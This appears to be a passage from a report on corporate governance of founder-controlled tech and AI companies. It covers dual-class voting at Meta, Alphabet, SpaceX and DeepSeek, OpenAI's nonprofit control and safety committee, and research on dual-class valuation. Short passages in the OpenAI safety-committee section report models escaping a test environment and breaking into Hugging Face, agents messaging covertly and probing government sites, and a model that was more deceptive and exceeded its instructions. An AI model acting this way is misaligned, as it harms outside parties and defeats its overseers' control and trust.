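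The founders' votes made more difference on pay. About 87% of Meta's outside votes favoured holding a vote on executive pay every year, but Meta holds one only every three years. At Alphabet, an estimated 59% of outside votes did not support the executive pay programme, but it passed with 81% of the total. Alphabet's shareholders will not vote on pay again until 2029.

These outside percentages are estimates because neither company publishes results by share class. Nearly 65% of Meta's outside votes supported a proposal to publish these results, but the founder's votes defeated it too. Meta's board had told shareholders that its existing disclosures were sufficient. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors, replied that Meta had not identified any significant burden in reporting the results separately.

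### Meta: virtual reality and AI

Zuckerberg has used his control to keep spending on virtual reality through years of investor complaints. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had lost more than half their value, the investor Brad Gerstner publicly asked the company to limit this spending to $5 billion a year and to cut staff costs by a fifth. Gerstner had no realistic way to replace the board. Zuckerberg announced more than 20,000 job cuts over the next few months but kept the virtual reality programme.

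In 2025 Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18% of Meta's $117.7 billion in costs, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). That is about $21 billion, more than four times Gerstner's limit. If all of it were wasted, Zuckerberg, with his 13% stake, would bear about $2.8 billion of the pre-tax loss, and other shareholders more than $18 billion.

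Meta's newer expansion is in AI. Its board described a programme of hiring, frontier models and data centres to pursue "personal superintelligence". Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* reported that at the May meeting, where outside proposals failed, Zuckerberg set out plans for AI in Meta's apps and advertising, for personal and business agents, and for hardware.

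Shareholders who object to the spending can only sell their shares or try to persuade Zuckerberg. The job cuts after 2022 suggest that persuasion sometimes works, at least when the share price is falling.

### The child-safety settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had harmed young users of Facebook and Instagram. Up to $17.1 billion would go to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The agreement ended a trial in Oakland (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, 2026).

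The states accused Meta of designing features that encouraged compulsive use. Under the settlement, Meta must pay and change its products, and courts can enforce the changes. The main agreement still needed court approval when the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced it.

New Mexico's attorney general objected that the settlement left out protections his state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). The settlement also leaves thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts unresolved, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

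The full payment would equal about 11 weeks of Meta's 2025 operating profit. Zuckerberg would bear roughly $2.3 billion of it through his stake, and other shareholders would bear nearly $16 billion. The Straits Times connected the settlement to Meta's years of resistance to activist shareholders, but that connection does not by itself show that investors with equal votes would have prevented the problem.

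The vote in May, three months before the settlement, casts doubt on that. A proposal for a report on linking executives' pay to child safety won only about 11% of outside votes. Some investors may have cared about child safety but disliked using pay to improve it, and earlier proposals asked for other things. An independent board might also have acted without waiting for a shareholder vote. Still, most outside shareholders do not seem to have demanded what Zuckerberg refused.

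State attorneys general forced the change, using consumer protection and child privacy laws that apply no matter who controls Meta. Shareholders could not easily have brought such a case, since *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* had confirmed that Meta's directors have no duty to protect shareholders' other investments.

### Alphabet: control without management

Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019 but remain directors on salaries of $1 a year. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* puts Page's voting power at 27.4% and Brin's at 25.3%. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the remaining shareholders would decide the vote.

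In 2012, Page and Brin used their own votes to approve a class of non-voting shares, Class C, which has helped them keep their joint majority. Outside shareholders had opposed the new class, according to two investors who proposed equal voting in 2026. Alphabet now pays employees in Class C stock, so its nearly $25 billion of stock-based pay in 2025 did not reduce the founders' voting power.

Alphabet's 5.46 billion Class C shares, 45% of all its shares, carry no votes. If each carried one, the founders' Class B shares would have about 38% of the votes instead of 52.7%. Page and Brin could then lose shareholder votes that they now win automatically. The current arrangement also leaves employees owning stock in the company without a say in who runs it.

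Recent filings show little sign that the founders use their control to enrich themselves. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Alphabet charged a company linked to Brin about $8.4 million for aircraft hangar space. Alphabet also paid about $1.6 million for other hangar space to a company owned by Page, Brin and former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its audit committee reviewed the terms of both deals, and the sums are tiny compared with its 2025 profit of $132 billion.

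There is also little sign that Page and Brin formally intervene in management. The board's executive committee, made up of Page, Brin and Pichai, did not meet in 2025. But Page and Brin can influence Pichai without formal meetings, because he knows that together they could replace the board that employs him.

### SpaceX: a chief executive only he can dismiss

Musk has a larger share of the votes than the controllers of Meta or Alphabet, and much stronger protection against dismissal. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 82.3%, assuming the underwriters buy their extra shares. Its share counts imply that he owns about 46% of the company, though To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control* reported 42.5%.

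Musk owns nearly half of SpaceX, so he would have great influence even with one vote per share. He also bears a much larger portion of the company's losses than Zuckerberg does at Meta. Under Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality, Musk could be tempted to accept a company loss of up to about $217 million in exchange for a private benefit worth $100 million. For Zuckerberg, the limit is about $770 million.

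Musk owns about 92% of SpaceX's Class B shares. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and only they can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this protection "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

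Musk could keep this protection with a much smaller stake. He has about 5.2 billion Class B shares, compared with about 480 million held by others. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when sold, so Musk could sell 90% of his and still have a majority of the class. If he also sold his Class A shares, he would own about 4% of SpaceX, but he would still choose most of the board and no one else could dismiss him.

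SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas law lets listed companies restrict shareholders' lawsuits and proposals, and SpaceX has used these powers extensively:

| What a shareholder might want to do | What SpaceX requires |
| --- | --- |
| Sue directors on the company's behalf | 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price |
| Put a proposal to a vote | 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, and a request for support to holders of 67% of the votes |
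| Sue over their own losses | An individual case without a jury, normally in the Texas Business Court |

A shareholder with a proposal would have to ask Musk for his support, because all other shareholders together have less than 18% of the votes. The small investors who put equal voting on the ballot at Meta and Alphabet would need allies who hold tens of billions of dollars in stock to do the same at SpaceX. Without that vote, outsiders would have no annual figure for how many shareholders object.

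The ban on class actions matters most to people with small losses. If a false statement cost 100,000 investors $1,000 each, they would lose $100 million in total, but few would pay a lawyer to recover $1,000. SpaceX also requires arbitration if another court refuses to send a case to Texas. *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) describes the system as among the most comprehensive that any major company had adopted at its listing. SpaceX warned investors that courts had not tested parts of it, and some of it may not survive a challenge.

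Shareholders who get to court in Texas must prove more than they would in Delaware. For a breach of duty by a director or officer, they must show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Texas applies this standard even when the director has a personal interest in a deal, and it does not require the independent approval that Delaware still requires under SB 21.

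This matters because Musk runs several companies that do business with one another. SpaceX is working with Tesla, his car company, on chip manufacturing and AI agents, and the two had not settled the financial terms when SpaceX filed its prospectus. SpaceX's charter also leaves Musk free to compete with the company and to take some business opportunities elsewhere.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

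In February 2026, SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX's other shareholders had to rely on him, or on directors he could replace, to set a fair price.

They also took on xAI's losses. The AI business, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion profit from SpaceX's satellite internet service. The loss was more than two-thirds of the equity SpaceX had raised since 2002 to build its rocket and satellite businesses, which was a little over $9 billion.

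Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a PBC, the same type of company as Anthropic, but xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, well before the merger. The change received little public attention at the time, and xAI had no equivalent of Anthropic's trust to resist it. A stated public purpose gives little protection when the person who controls the company no longer wants it.

CII (2026) objected in a letter before the listing that buyers of SpaceX's public shares would have "little or no voice" in the company's governance, even as their economic stake grew, but investors still bought the shares.

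### DeepSeek: investors without votes, except the state

Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed its growth. DeepSeek is private and publishes much less about its ownership than Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX. It took outside investment for the first time in 2026.

DIGITIMES reported that Liang had raised his direct stake from 1% to 34% beforehand by putting more capital into the company. Chinese law requires two-thirds of the votes for major changes such as mergers, so 34% is enough to block them.

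In June DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). They received no votes and could not sell for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported one exception, China's state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan himself.

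DeepSeek's second funding round suggested how much depended on Liang. Fan and Li (2026) reported that in July the company told prospective investors it was suspending the deal, days after comments attributed to Liang about competition between American and Chinese AI went viral. The timing does not prove that the comments were the cause. Sacra, a private-company research firm, cites a Crunchbase report that DeepSeek raised another $15.9 billion in October at a $90 billion valuation.

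The Chinese government is probably the only outsider that could force Liang out of DeepSeek. Its fund has votes that Tencent, the largest outside investor in the June round, lacks. The state also has regulatory powers over DeepSeek that no shareholder agreement can remove.

### The case for leaving founders in charge

Founders defend their control mainly by pointing to investments that impatient shareholders might have stopped. Page and Brin told investors in 2004 that Google's structure was "designed for stability over long time horizons". Alphabet's board repeated the argument in 2026, citing the company's early work on AI.

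Google's cloud computing business lost $5.6 billion in 2020, and a board under pressure to raise profits could have cut it back. In 2025 it made an operating profit of $13.9 billion on revenue of $58.7 billion, a margin of 24%, up from 14% a year earlier. Founder control may have helped Google persist, but it was not essential for building such a business, since Amazon and Microsoft built larger ones with one vote per share.

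Meta's recovery is often cited too. Its shares fell by nearly two-thirds in 2022 and almost tripled in 2023, so investors who sold in protest missed a large gain. But the recovery followed the job cuts that investors had asked for, and advertising produced the profits. The recovery is therefore much stronger evidence for Zuckerberg's management of the main business than for his spending on virtual reality.

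SpaceX has perhaps the best record of patience. It was founded in 2002, but by its own adjusted measure, its rocket business did not make sustained profits until 2018, and its satellite business did not until 2023. But SpaceX was private throughout, and its investors had chosen a risky company knowing they could not easily sell. Its history is better evidence for staying private than for giving a listed company's founder extra votes.

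Some long-term investments are still losing money. Alphabet's experimental businesses, including the driverless car company Waymo, lost $7.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $1.5 billion. Waymo may eventually justify the expense, as the cloud business did. But a founder can defend any current loss by promising later success, so outside shareholders have difficulty judging whether the founder is being patient or stubborn.

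AI spending now makes this problem larger. Alphabet's capital spending rose 74% to $91.4 billion in 2025, and its cloud profits give investors some early evidence of a return. SpaceX's AI business lost another $2.5 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the company told investors to expect several years of investment before sustained profits. Meta's shareholders had lost 11.5% over a year, according to a summary Boardroom Alpha published with the May voting results. If Meta's AI investment fails, Zuckerberg will still choose the directors who decide whether he stays.

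## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company that runs the business, and neither founders nor investors have the votes to overrule it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

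In 2023 OpenAI's business was a for-profit subsidiary of the nonprofit. Investors could earn profits up to a cap but had no vote on the nonprofit's directors. The board had six members: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders used their majority to remove Altman, and no shareholder could reverse the decision.

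The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Six months later, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the directors and misinformed them about the company's safety processes.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and had rights to use its technology, but it had no board seat and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

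Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion. An engineer expecting $2 million from the sale had to weigh that money against a reason the board would not explain. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

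A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. An ordinary board could hardly make that threat, but Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made it useless, because the same people could have built similar models at a company that no nonprofit controlled.

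The board's most immediate weakness was that the staff were loyal to Altman. The pending share sale reinforced that loyalty, and Microsoft had the money to hire employees who left. The only thing the directors could have supplied themselves was a public explanation for removing Altman. It might not have been enough, but without it even employees who cared about safety had little reason to take the board's side. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced its company's board more easily in 2025, because everyone could see the lost sales and an experienced chair was ready to take over. OpenAI's first interim chief executive supported Altman's return, and the board had to find a second within three days.

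A mission body with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive therefore needs evidence it can publish and a successor whom enough of the staff will accept before it acts. Anthropic's cash reserve would protect it from a sudden loss of funding. But the directors chosen by its trust could face a worse staff revolt than OpenAI's board did, since dismissing Dario Amodei might lead six other founders to leave with him.

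### The 2025 reorganisation

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that part after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. Delaware's review took over a year, according to the state Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

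When the reorganisation took effect on 28 October 2025, the for-profit subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no cap on investors' profits. Its charter adopts the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit exchanged its old rights for a block of stock and Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those carry almost no votes.

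| Holder | Part of the equity, October 2025 | Directors it appoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | All |
| Microsoft | About 27% | None |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% | None |

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) noted would make it one of the best-endowed charities in the world. New share issues reduce its percentage but not its power to appoint directors. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, counting the new money. If all of that bought new shares, the Foundation's part fell to

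26% × (852 − 122) / 852 ≈ 22.3%

or about $190 billion, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, calculated.

The stake gives the Foundation a reason to prevent costly mistakes, but caution can cost it money too. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by $40 billion, the Foundation would have about $9 billion less for charity.

Microsoft negotiated new terms at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider but won a contract to supply another $250 billion of computing. It also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first. If the events of 2023 were repeated, Microsoft could still offer departing OpenAI staff a place to continue much of their work.

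### One board supervising itself

The Foundation's weakest point is that its directors mostly supervise themselves. In early September 2026 it had ten directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

Not For Private Gain also found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs another large customer. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead a bank and a financial services company that buy OpenAI's products. These directors have reasons to want OpenAI's products released on time, though they can still act honestly.

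Later that month the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, was joining its board and the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment gives the Foundation a second director who has no seat on the company's board, and it gives the committee a member who can question technical safety arguments.

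### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the reorganisation in return for about 20 undertakings. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out that state's version, and Delaware's is similar. The main ones have gaps:

| Undertaking | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors | The Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares |
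| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security questions | OpenAI has not explained publicly which questions count |
| The safety committee can halt the release of a model | The contract that gives it an approval right is private |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | California's text requires a "current" director, and Christiano was new |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | It had published no report by early September 2026 |
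| California gets 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission | The memorandum gives the state no explicit veto |

The mission-only rule goes further than the balancing that PBC law requires. When OpenAI's directors decide whether a model is safe to release, they may not consider lost revenue or even the Foundation's financial interest as a shareholder. A board could avoid the rule by classifying a decision as commercial, so much depends on how "safety and security" is defined.

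Attorneys general can enforce these promises because OpenAI's parent is a charity. A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or vague to sue, so the state represents them. The Delaware Department of Justice identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general already supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and the memorandum adds a signed agreement. In it, OpenAI accepted that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle disputes. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

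If the safety committee ordered OpenAI to hold back a model and the company released it anyway, California could ask the court to enforce the memorandum without showing that the release had hurt shareholders. The state would not need to own stock, and the founders could not outvote it. Someone harmed by the model could not bring the same case, because the memorandum covers only the state and OpenAI.

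California can also learn about problems before they reach court. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The state can hire experts to examine a proposed change of control at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties. This makes it harder for the company to escape the state's supervision by moving, as SpaceX escaped Delaware's courts by moving to Texas.

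These powers depend on officials who may have other priorities. In the Hershey case, critics thought an attorney general had intervened too readily. With OpenAI, an attorney general seems more likely to be too reluctant to intervene, since a state could hesitate to obstruct one of its most valuable employers. The memorandum begins with several paragraphs about OpenAI's contribution to California's economy. A charity regulator is also better equipped to judge whether a nonprofit received a fair price for its assets than whether a model is safe.

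Some of the undertakings rely on the company to help oversee itself. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The company's board also decides which of its own members are independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Weissman overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, although Altman's reinstatement supports the criticism.

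### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, tried to enforce its mission as a private citizen by suing in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he wanted the court to undo the reorganisation, remove both men from their jobs, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion.

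On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland took about two hours to reject Musk's claims. It found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as DW reported. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with any breach. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal.

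The result is therefore little evidence of whether the reorganisation was lawful, but it shows the difficulty of leaving enforcement to private citizens. Musk could afford years of litigation, but he also owned a rival AI company, and OpenAI argued that his attempts to hire its staff for a competitor should count against him. An attorney general has no such conflict, and also has more time, because California law gives the state ten years to bring claims over charitable assets.

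### What the safety committee has decided

The trial produced the best public evidence about the safety committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the board. Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter became chair. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He added that nobody had resisted.

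This is stronger evidence than anyone has published about Anthropic's trust, because it shows a mission body changing what the company did. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that Kolter's testimony leaves unclear when and why the committee used its powers. A two-day delay to finish a test would be much weaker evidence of independence than a two-month delay that lost OpenAI customers. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

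In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As early as May, staff had noticed agents communicating through an improvised message board but had not understood what it meant. OpenAI placed its review of the incident under the safety committee's oversight (OpenAI, 2026). The company has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

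Kolter is entitled to attend company board meetings and receive the same information as the company's directors, but this does not help if managers withhold information from the directors. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation could probably insist on help, because the California memorandum requires the company to lend it staff free of charge. If they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

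The incident also exposed a possible gap in the committee's authority. The undertakings let it review how OpenAI develops models and require measures to reduce risks, and the strongest measure they mention is halting a release. The models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release. The committee's contract may also let it stop training, but the contract is private, so outsiders cannot check.

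OpenAI made several cautious decisions in the following months. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). That run restarted on 28 August. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that in late September the company paused training of its latest models after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and tended to exceed its instructions.

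None of these accounts identifies the safety committee as the decision-maker. The company announced the pauses in its own name, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained why it had shelved the model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that an internal advisory group "may" review such judgements and that the committee may oversee them. Managers could have made all three decisions themselves, perhaps knowing that the committee would otherwise intervene. The decisions are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept delay, but weak evidence that the Foundation forced it to.

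The committee appears to have approved an earlier Astra model. Сизов (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on releases and that OpenAI had deployed Astra in early September. That was about six weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

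Employees can take concerns to the committee, but they may doubt that it is safe to do so. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους* relayed CNBC's report that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers in the autumn of 2026. They had written to directors and the company's safety committees, urging OpenAI to suspend work on models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to their warnings and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle.

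### If OpenAI lists its shares

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. By early September, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the Foundation's powers or the safety committee's contract would stay the same after a listing.

If they do, public shareholders will have no part in choosing directors, whereas Anthropic's have a minority vote on three seats. The Foundation would have to approve nearly any new share that votes on OpenAI's directors, and would have to give California 21 days' notice before surrendering its exclusive right to appoint them. New investors might press for such a change, but the Foundation would not have to agree.

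### Compared with a trust and a founders' share

OpenAI's structure gives outsiders more ability to enforce the mission, while Anthropic's gives managers more formal freedom.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission body's power over the board | Appoints all directors | Elects four of seven, one with a committee's consent |
| Mission body's economic stake | Roughly 22% to 26% | None |
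| Managers' special votes | None for directors | 50.1% of the general vote |
| Who can override the mission body | No shareholder group | Founders with enough employee support |
| Public supervisor | Two attorneys general | None known |
| Overlap between the mission body and the board | Nine directors on both in September 2026 | No trustee is a director |

Anthropic does better on the last row of the table. Its trustees can judge the directors' work without judging their own, whereas most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would have to admit their own mistake. Altman has no special shares to protect him, but he sits on the board that supervises him, and his colleagues there know that the last attempt to dismiss him failed. He may have about as much freedom in daily business as Amodei.

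The difference would matter most in an open dispute. If OpenAI's safety committee blocked a model, Altman could not call a vote to overrule it, and a state could go to court if he ignored the order. At Anthropic, the founders could try to overrule the trust with employees' help, and no public official is known to be responsible for defending its purpose.

If the mission body is too lenient, the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI can still question its directors. But they would need to hear about a dangerous model before it caused harm, and OpenAI itself took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

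## What studies of founder-controlled companies have found

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each made an investment that impatient shareholders might have stopped, but a few famous examples are not enough to show whether founder control usually helps a company. Economists have therefore compared hundreds of dual-class companies with others. Investors tend to value young dual-class companies more highly than similar companies with equal votes, but the advantage disappears within about ten years. Whether the extra votes cause the early advantage or its disappearance is much less clear. Adams and Ferreira reviewed this research in 2008 and again in 2026, and both times found it inconclusive.

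Most of the studies use Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. A company with a market value of $30 billion and assets of $10 billion has a q of 3.

The main difficulty is selection. Founders can demand extra votes when investors badly want to own their companies, so dual-class companies might be worth more even if the votes had no effect on value. Suppose the votes have no effect, and 20 of 100 new companies have exceptional founders and are worth $3 billion each, while the other 80 are worth $2 billion each. Half of the exceptional founders get extra votes, but only a tenth of the others do. The average dual-class company is then worth about $2.56 billion, which is 20% more than the average single-class company, at about $2.12 billion.

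Founders do seem to bargain in this way. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aggarwal and colleagues of nearly 6,000 US listings, in which founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. Founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had plenty of money for their industry, because founders could then refuse the public market's terms. Anthropic was in a very strong position to bargain because demand for its shares far exceeded what it could meet.

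### Why a founder's vision might need protection

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue that control lets a founder pursue a vision whose value outsiders cannot verify. A founder may be right that a plan will pay off in ten years but have no way to prove it to investors who see only this year's losses. In a model by Chemmanur and Jiao, summarised by Adams and Ferreira, a founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks worse at first. With one vote per share, poor early results make a challenge for control more likely, so the founder may choose the quick project. Extra votes remove that pressure, but they also protect an untalented founder who stops trying.

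Bebchuk and Kastiel reply that this case for founder control weakens over time, as the founder carries out the original plan or changes in the industry make it outdated, and as the founder's stake shrinks. They also expect controllers to keep their extra votes too long. If equal voting would raise a company's value by $1 billion, a controller with 10% of the equity would gain only $100 million from giving up control.

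Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, put the two sides into one model. The founder first chooses how much effort *x* to put into the company, which then earns *x*e^(*gt*) in year *t*, where *g* is its growth rate. Each year the founder diverts a fraction of these earnings to private ends:

*b* = *φ*(1 − e^(−*τt*))

Here *φ* is the most the founder will ever divert, and *τ* is how quickly the founder becomes entrenched. With one vote per share, shareholders can dismiss the founder once the work is done, and founders who expect this put in less effort. Giving the founder extra votes therefore increases effort at the start but lets diversion grow.

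Suppose extra votes raise effort, and so earnings, by 10%, while *φ* is 20% and *τ* is 0.1. The founder diverts 1.9% of earnings in year one and 12.6% in year ten. Compared with shareholders of an equal-vote company, outside shareholders receive about 8% more in year one, about the same in year six, and 4% less in year ten. The timing depends entirely on the numbers chosen, but under this model both theories could be right about the same company at different ages.

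### What insiders do with extra votes

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick built the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity, and less when they had more of the votes.

To correct for selection, Gompers and colleagues looked for features that might influence a company's share structure without affecting its value, such as whether it bore a person's name. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this works, because the presence of a founder or family may affect value. With the correction, the apparent harm from insiders' extra votes almost disappeared, while the benefit from their equity generally remained. The study is therefore better evidence that insiders should have money at risk than that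 extra votes are harmful. This is a concern for Anthropic because its founders plan to give away most of their shares, which would leave them with less money at risk.

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to examine what managers did with their power. They divided insiders' percentage of the votes by their percentage of the economic rights, and the ratio averaged about 2.2. The table shows what happened when the ratio rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ), which was about 2 in the first two samples and 1.5 in the third.

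| Subject | Sample | Estimated change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 503 companies | An extra dollar held by the company was worth 8 cents less to outside shareholders |
| Chief executive's pay | 150 companies | About $1.05 million more a year |
| Acquisitions | 410 deals by 189 companies | The buyer's five-day share return was about 1 percentage point lower |

Managers with a high ratio were also less likely to withdraw from acquisitions that investors disliked. Among the quarter of acquisitions that investors liked least, the predicted chance of withdrawal was 9.3% at companies with the lowest ratios and 0.6% at those with the highest.

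Masulis and colleagues adjusted for size, industry and other differences, and ran further tests to correct for selection, but Adams and Ferreira still consider the evidence mostly correlational. They also point out that the ratio of votes to equity can rise either because a founder gains votes or because the founder's equity stake shrinks. If a founder with 60% of the votes cuts an equity stake from 30% to 15%, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4 with no change in votes, so the harm may come from the smaller stake. At Anthropic the founders' ratio is already about 4.7, and it would reach about 20 after their donations if the recipients voted the donated shares independently. Few companies in the sample came close to that, so these estimates are not a reliable basis for predicting Anthropic's acquisitions or pay.

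### A premium that fades with age

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, followed companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that listed within two years of them. Each pair also had similar assets and, as far as possible, similar profitability before listing.

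At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the single-class companies they were paired with, a premium of about 14%. The premium shrank over the next six years and became a discount seven to nine years after listing. When the companies were compared without pairing, the dual-class ones looked less valuable from the start, because they tend to be larger and in different industries. This may explain why older studies found only a discount.

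The early premium came from companies with founders aged 49 or younger in senior positions, as Goshen and Hamdani's theory would suggest. The results also fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's prediction. The average wedge grew from about 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years. Companies whose wedge had grown lost about 0.5 of q relative to single-class companies, while the others lost about 0.2, too little to distinguish from chance. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies gave up their unequal votes within nine years.

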